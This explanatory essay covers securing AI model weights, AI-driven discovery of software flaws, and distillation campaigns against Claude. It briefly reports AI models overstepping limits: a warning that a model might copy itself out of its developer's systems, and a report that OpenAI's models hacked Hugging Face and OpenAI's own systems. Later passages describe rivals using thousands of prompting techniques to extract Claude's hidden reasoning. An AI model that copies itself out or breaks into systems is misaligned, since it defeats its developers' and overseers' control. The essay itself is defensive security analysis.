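Confidential computing, the chip-level encryption that Brundage pins his hopes on, would make breaking into a server much less useful. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed in 2024 that it was the right next step, but Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps two years later. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the protection depends partly on the server's main processor, so the AI chip can't stay secure on its own if that processor fails. Chip makers also don't claim that the protection withstands attackers who can physically handle the hardware. And an intruder might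 combine several permitted operations to get the weights out.

In principle, better chips could protect weights even from the owner of the data centre, which would answer the objection about cloud companies. But new security features take years to design, and AI developers have to persuade chip makers to include them early on. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts ranked confidential computing fourth among the most important work still to do in AI security, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth.

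Chips can't stop people who have legitimate access. Thiergart and colleagues propose five grades of staff clearance, with interviews of employees and their references at the top grades, close monitoring, and a second person's approval for critical actions. Background checks alone are a weak defence, since even the wartime government failed to catch the spies at Los Alamos. Requiring a second person's approval is stronger, because if one custodian in 100 secretly worked for a foreign state, only about one random pair in 10,000 would consist of two such people. But a capable intelligence service would try to get two of its recruits onto the same shift, so companies would have to keep changing the pairs.

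AI models can be insiders too. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a model might try to copy itself out of its developer's systems. *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models hacked the company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 and, during the same incident, broke into OpenAI's own systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets.

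Outside testers, known as red teams, can check whether all these defences work together. RAND calls for outside reviews from SL2 upwards and, at SL4, regular attempts to steal the weights. Nevo wants the National Security Agency, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command to run such exercises every quarter, using zero-days, physical break-ins and real employees' passwords, because commercial testers can't reproduce everything a state can do. Participants in the study by Gekker and colleagues rated standards for this kind of testing as the second most cost-effective priority. Several of the study's authors disclose that they work for a company that sells such tests, but the participants did the ranking.

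Red teams are better at finding weaknesses than at proving that none remain. If a red team had a one-in-seven chance of defeating a company's security in each quarterly exercise, the company would still have about a 5% chance of withstanding all 20 exercises over five years.

### Can a file in constant use resist a state?

Brundage half-jokingly calls people "security doomers" if they think that AI systems can't be protected from sophisticated states, or that protecting them would slow research too much to be worth it. He considers this view reasonable but thinks the people who hold it are trying to protect too much, since a company can concentrate on the weights instead of every idea, plan and document. He argues that attackers usually succeed by exploiting software or deceiving people, and rarely by getting into a deep vault. With the right design, weights could sit in something like a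 vault while questions and answers pass through a few well-understood channels.

Pessimists can point to many breaches of organisations that had invested heavily in security. RAND mentions severe ones at US intelligence agencies, Google, Microsoft and Iran's nuclear programme. States also reuse their tools and access, so another attack costs them much less than it would a newcomer. RAND's researchers also assume that states know attack methods that defenders have never heard of.

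Some of these examples apply to weights more than others. Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant, shows that a state can get a small program into a heavily guarded site, but someone stealing weights has to get more than a terabyte out. Designers can restrict large outbound transfers much more easily than they can find every small piece of malicious code coming in. The breaches at intelligence agencies are more worrying because secrets did get out.

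Brundage would count it as success if stealing a model cost much more than recreating it. The Stuxnet operation reportedly cost around a billion dollars, about twice as much as training Grok 4, so by that standard an operation like it would already be a poor way to obtain such a model. But the comparison works only for a thief who could train an equivalent model. A state that can't buy enough chips to do so might pay far more than the price of training. Making theft expensive is therefore a better defence against rival companies than against a government under export controls.

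The two sides also disagree about how much research speed to give up. In the enclaves that Thiergart and colleagues describe, researchers can't try out code interactively, because the company must test and sign every program first. They can experiment more freely elsewhere on the isolated network, but without direct access to the weights. Brundage says a company couldn't sustain a measure that slowed its research by half or annoyed its researchers so much that they left for a competitor. Requiring government clearances would exclude many of the foreign researchers American companies depend on.

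Even a smaller slowdown adds up. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of its rivals, and new security measures slow its research by 20%. It loses about 2.4 months of its lead each year, and all of it in two and a half years. A theft could end the same lead in a day, but it might never happen, while the slowdown is certain. A company that thinks only of its own profits may well risk the theft. Nevo adds that the company would bear only a fraction of the harm if an enemy misused its model. This is a good argument for public funding or for rules that apply to all developers, since either would reduce the disadvantage of being careful.

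Nobody has shown that a model serving millions of people can withstand a top-priority state operation, and Brundage doesn't claim that anyone has. His optimism is easier to share for an isolated model that a company uses only internally, because the company can restrict everything that leaves the system. Even then, technical measures may not be enough. The leaders and experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage by other states first, above every technical measure.

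### Leaks and intrusions so far

The best-known losses of weights came from copies that developers had given out themselves. In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access, and about a week later somebody posted the weights online. In January 2024, the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked one of its models. RAND counts at least one of these, and arguably both, as an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time. Neither leak required breaking into the developer's servers, which is a strong argument for having fewer copies.

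Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of weights from a developer's own systems as of December 2025, and none appears to have come to light in the year since. However, people got close to other secrets in two incidents in October 2026.

*AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the security start-up Cathedral used AI agents to get into Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems in less than 12 hours. The agents got in through another company's software, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). They reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion but said that it exposed no model weights or source code, and that Cathedral had overstated the risk.

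If that account is right, the separation between office systems and weights worked. But a spy could still use what the agents found. Salary records can help identify employees who might accept a bribe, and internal messages may contain algorithmic insights. RAND counts an attack as successful if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even when several more steps remain.

In the other incident, police arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October, accusing the engineer of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. TechSpot reported that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. A hidden microphone could pick up plans and research ideas, but not a terabyte of weights.

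The lack of confirmed thefts is better evidence about criminals than about some other attackers. Criminals who stole a leading model would probably try to sell it, demand a ransom or publish it, as happened with LLaMA, and other people would notice. No criminals have visibly done so, which suggests that the largest developers have kept their weights from them so far.

An intelligence service that stole model weights would keep the theft secret and run the model in private. RAND notes that most intrusions by highly capable groups go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. A state could have stolen weights in 2025 without the victim knowing by the end of 2026.

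## Does AI make repeated attack cheaper?

Breaking into a well-defended network usually takes people who can find flaws that everyone else has missed. Few people can do this, which has limited how often even a rich attacker can make a serious attempt. AI models can now do much of this work. A defence that would hold against ten serious attempts a year may not hold against ten thousand, so any estimate of how long weights will stay secret depends on what an attempt costs.

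### Zero-days before AI

An attacker can use a zero-day, or unknown software flaw, only until somebody else finds it and the maker repairs it. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 RAND study, Ablon describes 207 zero-days that a private research group held between 2002 and 2016, along with the exploits (attack programs) the group wrote for them. Ablon calls the group BUSBY and treats it as a stand-in for a state's hackers. Over the 14 years, 40% of the flaws became public.

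To include the other 60% in the average, Ablon used a statistical method that counts each surviving flaw up to the last date it was known to be secret. The flaws stayed secret for 6.9 years on average. A quarter became public within about 1.5 years, and another quarter stayed secret for more than 9.5 years. Ablon couldn't find any feature that reliably distinguished the long-lived flaws, probably because there were too few to compare.

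Ablon also found that 0.87% of the flaws BUSBY was holding became public within 90 days and 5.7% within a year. A constant risk of 5.7% a year would give an average life of about 17 years, but the 6.9-year average implies a yearly risk of more than 13%. Much of the difference is probably due to the method, because the 5.7% is a median over many one-year periods, and a few years with many disclosures would hardly affect it. Anyone relying on such a secret would be wise to assume the higher risk.

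Clary (2017), in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, pointed out that Ablon counted how often flaws became public, while critics of government hacking worry about how often a hostile intelligence service secretly finds the same flaw. Clary thought the public figure might overstate the danger, because American and foreign agencies may search in different software. It could also understate the danger, since a rival agency that finds a flaw and keeps it secret leaves no public trace. The figure also leaves out theft of the hacking tools themselves, which had happened to both the NSA and the CIA.

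In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris used the records of four software projects to count how often more than one party reported the same flaw. They found duplicate reports for 268 of 2,649 flaws, or about 10%, with a range from 2.4% for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, to 21.9% for Google's Android. They put the overall rate at 10 to 15%, higher than the 1 to 6% in earlier estimates.

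These flaws came from well-known products that many people search, often for a reward, so they probably include more duplicates than a private collection would. But makers normally fix a reported flaw within months, which leaves little time for a second person to find it. Others would have much longer to find a flaw that somebody hid for years.

Even the higher estimates imply that a state with a zero-day in an AI company's software could often expect to keep using it for a year or more, and sometimes for a decade.

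### Twenty dollars a try

In April 2026 Anthropic published test results for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected partners. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe putting the model in an isolated system with a program's source code and asking it to find a vulnerability. To avoid finding the same flaw hundreds of times, they assigned each copy of the model a different file, starting with the files most likely to contain a serious flaw. Another copy then checked whether each reported flaw was real and important.

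The oldest flaw they describe was a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When two computers exchange data, the receiver reports which pieces have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. The code didn't check where a reported range began, and it compared position numbers in a way that fails when they are too far apart. An attacker could therefore send a position that the system treated as both before a gap and after it. OpenBSD then deleted the only entry in its list, tried to attach a new entry to the deleted one, and crashed.

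Carlini and colleagues ran the model on OpenBSD about 1,000 times for less than $20,000, or roughly $20 a run. It found a 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other problems. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but they couldn't have known in advance which run would succeed. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a video program that researchers have tested very heavily, cost about $10,000. One of the flaws the model found in FFmpeg was 16 years old, though it would be hard to use in an attack.

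An attacker who finds a flaw still needs an exploit for it. More than 70% of BUSBY's exploits took a month or less to develop. In less than a day, and for under $2,000, Mythos Preview wrote one that gives an ordinary user full control of a Linux machine. In a test on known Firefox flaws, it produced 181 working exploits, whereas Anthropic's previous model had produced two in several hundred attempts. The test left out some of the browser's protections, so the exploits wouldn't have been enough to take over a real user's computer.

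Anthropic has a commercial interest in impressive results, but outsiders have confirmed many of them. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) reports that independent firms judged 90.6% of 1,752 findings by the model to be genuine. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* says that one release of Firefox fixed 271 flaws found with Mythos Preview, after an earlier model had led to 22 fixes. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, Mozilla hadn't seen any flaws that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, so the main change was in price and quantity.

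Other models can also find flaws at a low price, even without the source code. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the compiled files of twelve core Windows components. The models found 146 previously unknown flaws that still worked on a version of Windows released nine months later, for $53,500 in model fees, or about $370 per flaw. The researchers counted any flaw that let an ordinary user crash the system, so some would be of little use to a thief.

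Low prices also make it worthwhile to repeat a search. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested how well models could find flaws that other AI systems had already discovered. Four passes over the same code found about 12 to 20 more flaws per model than a single pass. Dividing the passes among different models worked better still, because each missed different flaws.

Lohn showed that more attempts alone needn't defeat a layered defence, but better attacks may also weaken each layer. If each layer's failure rate in Lohn's ten-layer example rose from 43% to 60%, one attempt in 165 would get through instead of one in 4,600, and the defender would need seven more layers to bring the rate back down. For a company guarding weights, an attacker's new skill at finding flaws may therefore matter more than the number of attempts.

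### Many people finding the same flaw

The same tools can also expose an attacker's zero-days. In April 2026 Willison quoted Willy Tarreau, a Linux developer, as saying that the security team for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, was receiving between five and ten reports a day, up from two or three a week about two years earlier. Most of the recent reports were correct. The team was also seeing duplicate reports every day, in which two people had found the same flaw, and Tarreau said this had never happened before.

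In May Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux kernel's development, complained of "enormous duplication" on the security team's mailing list. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* reports that, according to new kernel documentation, several researchers regularly reported the same flaws found with AI, often on the same day. Kernel maintainers have since asked people to treat any flaw they find with AI as already public, Lbath and colleagues report. In October three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a language many websites run on, within six weeks. Attackers were trying to use it before the agreed publication date.

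Some flaws are harder to find twice. Kim and colleagues looked at 110 cases in which a model discovered an unknown Windows flaw. In 77 of them, another model had already examined the same part of the program at a comparable stage of its search but never reported the flaw. The duplicates on the Linux list come from many people using similar tools on public code, so they probably include the flaws that are easiest for those tools to find.

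A state that has kept a zero-day for years should now expect to lose it sooner if a popular model can find it. That helps the AI company whose network the state hoped to enter. But the state can also use models to find replacements, and it will look for flaws that the common tools miss. The results of *HoF-Bench* suggest that the company can make this harder by searching its own software with several models.

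### What attackers have done so far

Criminals and some state-backed groups have started to use AI agents to break into networks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described the trend in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published on 24 November 2026. The attackers combine software written for security testing with cheap open-weight models or illicitly resold access to closed ones. One such tool, Artex, was reportedly behind an intrusion at the European Commission (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026).

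The NCSC said that these tools work faster than human attackers, search more thoroughly, learn immediately from failed attempts and cost little to run on a large scale. In minutes, they can find a forgotten password or unprotected connection that might once have gone unnoticed for years. But the agency also said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and that good security practice would have stopped nearly everything it had seen. The tools are also easy to detect because they are noisy, although the NCSC warned that future versions may be quieter.

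This kind of attack threatens a developer's algorithmic insights more than its weights. A thief looking for insights may need only one forgotten password to a chat system, while the weights should be behind many more barriers. If each attempt is easy to detect, a company that monitors its network can learn from the failures too. The NCSC's account contains little about leading intelligence services, which are good at avoiding detection.

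Public records don't yet show that attackers have become faster at using newly disclosed flaws. Lbath and colleagues compared more than 300,000 entries in the public register of software flaws with a US government list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Among flaws added to the list within 90 days of entering the register, the median delay was between two and five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Between 24% and 30% of these flaws were added to the list on or before the day they entered the register, with no clear trend.

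The security company Mandiant reports that the average time between the release of a fix and the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. In 2025, the average attack came an estimated week before the fix. Most of that fall happened before AI systems were finding flaws in real software, so AI can't be the main cause.

More flaws are coming to light. The register gained 89,749 entries in the first ten months of 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Among flaws whose age Lbath and colleagues could determine, severe ones at least ten years old were turning up 6 to 11 times as often as in 2025. Most of that increase came from the overall rise in reports, but the share of old flaws also rose.

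None of these figures measures how long attackers now keep a zero-day before anyone else finds it. Nobody seems to have repeated Ablon's study with a private collection from the AI period, and Lbath and colleagues still cite its 5.7% figure. The surge in old flaws suggests some long-lived zero-days are becoming public sooner. But a state could still be using others against AI companies, and those wouldn't appear in any public record.

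Detected attacks also lag behind what models can do. Mythos Preview has turned published browser fixes into exploits within hours. Two AI models have solved the hardest hacking exercise built by the UK's AI Security Institute, which contained no deliberately planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). On 1 December 2026 the NCSC called this result "a significant step up in cyber capability".

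### Will the flaws run out?

If software contains a limited number of flaws, defenders could eventually find and repair nearly all of them. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that when attackers and defenders both invest more, the growth can help attackers at first and defenders later. In a land war, a few invaders can slip through a thinly guarded border, but once both armies are large enough, the defender can cover all of it. Software may work the same way. When both sides search only a little, they mostly find different flaws, so the attacker's remain usable. As their searches become very thorough, the defender will have already repaired most of the flaws the attacker finds.

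A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a program has N flaws, and each side independently finds a share f of them. The attacker can use only those that the defender has missed, which on average leaves:

> N × f × (1 − f)

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws for the attacker, out of 100 in the program | Chance of having at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 25 | Over 99.9% |
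| 90% | 9 | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

The attacker's supply is largest when each side has found half of the flaws, and it shrinks as both keep searching. But an attacker who needs only one flaw will almost certainly have one until both searches are nearly complete. This is a serious problem for a company guarding a single secret, although one flaw would rarely be enough to steal the weights.

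The calculation also assumes that the two sides search independently. If both use the same model, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps a defender who searches first and repairs quickly. The duplicate reports to the Linux team suggest that such overlap is common. If the attacker has a better or different model, the defender is less likely to have already found the same flaws.

*Milk or Wine* (2006), by Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter, looked for signs that OpenBSD, the system in which Mythos Preview later found the 27-year-old flaw, was running out of flaws to find. It followed fifteen versions over seven and a half years. Of the flaws reported in that time, 62% were already in the code when the study began. People reported fewer of these old flaws as time went on, so the old code seemed to be getting safer, though slowly. The old flaws had a median life of at least 2.6 years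 after the study began.

Eric Rescorla had found no clear depletion of flaws in other mature software, and Lbath and colleagues treat the question as still open. The new discoveries in OpenBSD suggest one reason why. Reports may fall because people have found most of what their current methods can detect, while many flaws remain for a better method to find. If a company audits its software until it finds nothing more, the next model could still find new flaws.

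Mozilla is more hopeful. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, called the flaws "finite" and said defenders could at last find them all. Carlini and colleagues also expect defenders to benefit more in the long run, though attackers may have the advantage during the transition. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agrees that the technology favours defenders if they can fix flaws and get the fixes to users quickly.

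So far, the supply of undiscovered flaws shows little sign of running out. The public register grew by 16,949 entries in October 2026, almost four times as many as in January. In the Windows tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol found 43 new flaws in the last third of its search, up from 22 in the middle third. Two other models had almost stopped finding new flaws by then, but this reflects the limits of those models more than a shortage of flaws in Windows. Developers also keep introducing new flaws as they write new code.

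Fixing flaws may limit defenders more than finding them does. Pesoli and Errico (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, argue that the scarce resource is now the time of people who review and release fixes. Lbath and colleagues found that outside maintainers had fixed only 5 to 26% of the flaws that various programmes reported to them in bulk. Companies that searched their own code did much better, and three released many times more fixes than before.

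An AI company only needs to secure the small part of the world's software that stands between an intruder and the weights, and it can make that part smaller. Linux maintainers have removed a batch of old drivers containing dozens of known flaws, according to TechSpot (2026). Deleting code also removes its undiscovered flaws. Programming languages that prevent common memory errors help too. Such errors fell from 76% of the flaws in Android in 2019 to below 20% in 2025, as Google wrote more of its new code in these languages.

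This favours the isolated enclaves of the SL5 proposal, which run a limited amount of tested code, over an ordinary company network with hundreds of products. Even in an enclave, fixing a flaw doesn't remove an intruder who has already used it, so the company also has to search for intruders each time it finds a serious flaw.

### People and suppliers

A single software fix can protect every machine that installs it, which helps defenders, but there is no equivalent fix for human error. Employees taught to recognise fake emails will still make mistakes when they are tired or in a hurry, and new employees have to learn from the beginning. If each of 2,000 employees has a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving away a password during a campaign of such emails, the chance that at least one does so is 86%.

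AI makes these campaigns cheaper. Sophos (2026), which sells security products, says that AI helps fraudsters write more convincingly in more languages and deceive more people at once. In one case, fraudsters spent months sending a British victim lessons and messages about AI before taking hundreds of thousands of pounds. An attacker with a valid login doesn't need a zero-day, and Sophos also reports that, for the first time in more than three years, ransomware gangs get into victims' networks mainly through accounts and login details.

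A company can limit what a deceived employee can give away, even though it can't make its employees impossible to deceive. Physical security keys and two-person approval should remain useful as fake messages get better, because they don't depend on anyone spotting the fake. But they do little to stop an employee from revealing an algorithmic insight to someone who seems to be a colleague.

AI lowers the cost of some attacks more than others. Models may help a spy choose which engineer to approach, but they can't remove the risk of exposure. An attacker who can search software for flaws at $20 a run may therefore do most of the early work by computer and use human recruits only for the last barriers.

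Suppliers are also difficult to secure because even if a company inspects a product thoroughly, every update brings new code, and an attacker who has broken into the supplier can hide something there. Waiting to inspect each update used to be fairly safe. Now that models can turn a published fix into an attack within hours, the NCSC wants organisations to install fixes within hours too. A company that follows this advice has to accept its suppliers' code with little inspection, but taking a week to inspect an update would leave a known flaw open for that week. An isolated network makes waiting safer, because an outsider who knows about the flaw still has to find a way to reach it.

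## Can a model be copied through its answers?

A rival can gain the abilities of a closed model by training its own model on the closed model's answers. The developer sells these answers to the public, so the rival can buy enough of them without using a zero-day exploit or bribing an administrator. In 2026 Anthropic and the US government accused Chinese companies of doing this with many millions of answers.

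### How distillation works

The rival first chooses an ability, such as repairing software, and collects or writes thousands of questions that call for it. It sends the questions to the closed model, known as the teacher, and saves the answers. It then checks the answers, for example by running the code, and discards the bad ones. Finally, it fine-tunes its own model, the student, to give the teacher's answers to the same questions. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is especially useful for training a student because it contains the steps as well as the result.

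A developer can distil its own model more thoroughly than an outside customer can, because it can see the probability the teacher model assigns to every possible next word. After "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might assign 93% to "Canberra" and 5% to "Sydney" (the figures are invented), so the student model also learns that "Sydney" is the most likely wrong answer. An outside customer usually sees only the word "Canberra". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls training on the answers alone black-box distillation and lists the missing probabilities among its drawbacks.

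A rival can also use the teacher to grade the student's answers. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training reinforces whatever earned a high score. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how DeepSeek had Claude, Anthropic's model, supply such scores by grading answers against set criteria. Because the student learns from scores instead of copying the teacher's answers, and judging an answer is often easier than producing one, the student could in principle become better at the task than its teacher.

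### Why the weights stay hidden

A distilled student behaves like its teacher but has different weights. Researchers have also tried to calculate the weights themselves from a model's answers, and this works for very simple models. In 2016 Florian Tramèr and colleagues attacked online prediction services, some of which used a formula called logistic regression. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results with a constant, and turns the total into a probability p. Anyone who sees the exact probability can reverse the last step:

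> ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The customer chose the inputs x and knows p, so each answer gives one equation for the unknown weights w and the constant b. A model with ten inputs has eleven unknowns, so the customer can find them all with eleven well-chosen questions.

A large language model has billions or trillions of weights in many layers, and no such simple equation connects them to its answers. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models, but no other layers, for less than $20. They used scores that the service returned along with the text, a feature that OpenAI and Google later restricted. Developers can therefore do a lot to protect weights from this kind of reconstruction by returning only text, but text alone is enough to train a student model.

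### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to get more than 16 million answers from Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that run large numbers of accounts. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of other customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

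In a June letter to US senators, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of holding 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, put Alibaba's total for May to July at more than 151 million exchanges and accused seven Chinese developers in all.

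| Developer | Anthropic's February figure | Anthropic's September figure |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
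| SenseTime | Not accused | No figure |

The counts cover different periods, and not every exchange became a training example. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' questions to Claude, presented its answers as their own models' work, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Even so, Alibaba's figure rose sharply. At least 120 million of its exchanges between May and July were missing from the June letter, so either the campaign sped up after Anthropic noticed it or the first count missed many exchanges.

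Also in September, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had been distilling versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the core of these companies' strategy.

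Parts of the advisory look careless. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but both were released later. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI publishes for anyone to use. They also say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data taken from Claude Fable 5, but the only attempt on Fable that Anthropic describes was by Z.ai. These problems don't undermine the main charge, which Anthropic supports in more detail. Anthropic says it identified the companies through internet addresses, technical details of their requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. But it has published only samples of its findings, so outsiders can't fully check them.

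The Chinese embassy had already dismissed a similar White House accusation in April as "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the Chinese newspaper Global Times covered the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, told the newspaper that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic wanted to hold China back. Distillation is common, as Anthropic agrees, but this doesn't answer the charge about fraudulent accounts.

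### How much a student learns

In 2023 Gudibande and colleagues warned that distilled models imitate their teacher's style without acquiring its underlying ability, as *AI-assisted annotations* recalls. Researchers found a similar pattern in *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), where a student with fewer than a billion weights learned to summarise and label texts. For each quality of the summaries, they calculated how much of the gap between student and teacher the training had closed:

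> (trained student − untrained student) / (teacher − untrained student)

The student model closed 92% of the gap in summary length but only 12% of the gap in faithfulness to the source, because avoiding invented facts takes more understanding than imitating length.

On a narrow task, a student can do better than this for very little money. In *StepGap* (2026), the task was to identify which steps of an argument lacked evidence. A student with 7 billion weights kept 87% of the teacher's score after two hours of training on a single chip, using $8 worth of the teacher's answers. A different student failed almost completely at first, which the researchers blamed on a technical problem. When the researchers used the first student's judgements to train another model, that model improved only about half as much as it did with the teacher's, so a high score on the original task can exaggerate how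 much of the teacher's usefulness has passed to the student.

These student models are tiny, so results from them are weak evidence of how much a rival's answers would help a company that already has a strong model. To measure that, researchers would need to train two copies of a leading model, one with the rival's answers and one without. The number of exchanges is a poor substitute because it reflects how much a company wanted the answers rather than how much they improved its model.

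Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* judged that the 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek in the February accusation would have a negligible effect on its next model and were probably the work of a small team. That was reasonable at the time, but Anthropic's count for two weeks in July is about 80 times as high. Interconnects also considered Claude's skill at carrying out long tasks much more valuable to copy than what earlier versions offered.

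Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the accused companies collected. It also says a student model can come closer to dangerous biological or hacking abilities even if the exchanges contain little about those subjects, because it improves at reasoning in general. The student doesn't acquire the teacher's safeguards. If this is right, a developer can't solve the problem by having its model refuse dangerous questions, since a rival could learn enough from the answers to harmless ones. But Anthropic wants governments to act against distillation, and its report gives no measurements that others could check.

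### Can a follower catch up completely?

In Anthropic's July 2026 statement on open-weight models, Amodei wrote that distillation can't give China AI abilities that match or exceed America's, but can bring its best models to "within a few months" of the American ones. Distillation needs far less computing power than training from scratch, so he sees it as a partial way around export controls on chips.

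There is good reason to expect a delay, because a company can't collect a model's answers until the model is on sale and then needs time to train, by which point the developer may have something better. The delay Amodei describes is close to the seven months by which Epoch AI estimated Chinese models have lagged on average since 2023, a figure Mahmood cited in testimony to Congress. But that average includes a period before the campaigns the agencies describe, so it can't show how much of the catching up is due to distillation.

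Amodei's upper limit is less certain. It holds for a student that only imitates one teacher. The agencies say the Chinese companies try to take the best abilities of each American model. A student that combined those abilities could be better overall than any of its teachers. A company can also use a teacher to grade its student's attempts, as DeepSeek allegedly did. Distillation alone may never produce a leader, but a company can combine it with its own research.

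### What the defences cost honest customers

Limiting each account's queries does little against a rival with thousands of accounts. The Alibaba campaign described in Anthropic's June letter averaged about 26 exchanges a day per account. Many honest programmers have more than that, so a limit low enough to stop the campaign would also have blocked those programmers.

Anthropic also checks customers' identities. It can demand proof of identity from accounts that seem to resell Claude or operate from countries it doesn't serve, and it bans those that fail. It has tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, because fraudsters most often used these to get access. These checks make access harder for the students and small companies those accounts are meant to help, and for anyone who lacks the right documents or has a good reason to stay anonymous.

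SenseTime allegedly bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from middlemen who had saved them. The questions came from ordinary users, so they wouldn't have looked like distillation, and even perfect identity checks would not have stopped this method.

Anthropic also runs software that looks for suspicious patterns, such as tens of thousands of similar requests from coordinated accounts. The software has to flag very few honest requests by mistake, because they are much more common than requests from distillers. Suppose one request in 100 comes from a distiller, and the software catches 90% of those but also flags 1% of honest requests. Out of 10,000 requests, it flags 90 from distillers and 99 from honest customers. The software also has to catch nearly all of the distillers' requests. If Anthropic had blocked 99% of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, 1.5 million would still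 have got through, far more than the 1,000 examples that can be enough for fine-tuning.

NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful for training. With the error rates in the example above, more than half of the altered answers would go to honest customers. These customers could complain about a refusal, but they may rely on a slightly worse answer without knowing it is worse. The agencies also say the accused companies check the quality of answers to detect such countermeasures.

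### Hiding the reasoning

Developers often hide a model's full reasoning and show customers only a summary, or nothing. This keeps rivals from getting the text most useful for copying the model, but also makes it harder for honest customers to check how the model reached an answer.

Rivals still try to extract the reasoning. Anthropic describes one that sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to make Claude reveal its reasoning. The vast majority failed, but the rival then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. Like Swire's hacker with many copies of a program, the rival lost little when an attempt failed. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly found a way to recover reasoning that Anthropic had replaced with a coded reference.

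Anthropic now stops new accounts from editing the parts of a conversation that led to a piece of reasoning. This blocks a common trick but could also inconvenience developers who edit long conversations for legitimate reasons. OpenAI has had a similar problem. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the security company Xint found a flaw in one of OpenAI's processes that let researchers move records of reasoning between models.

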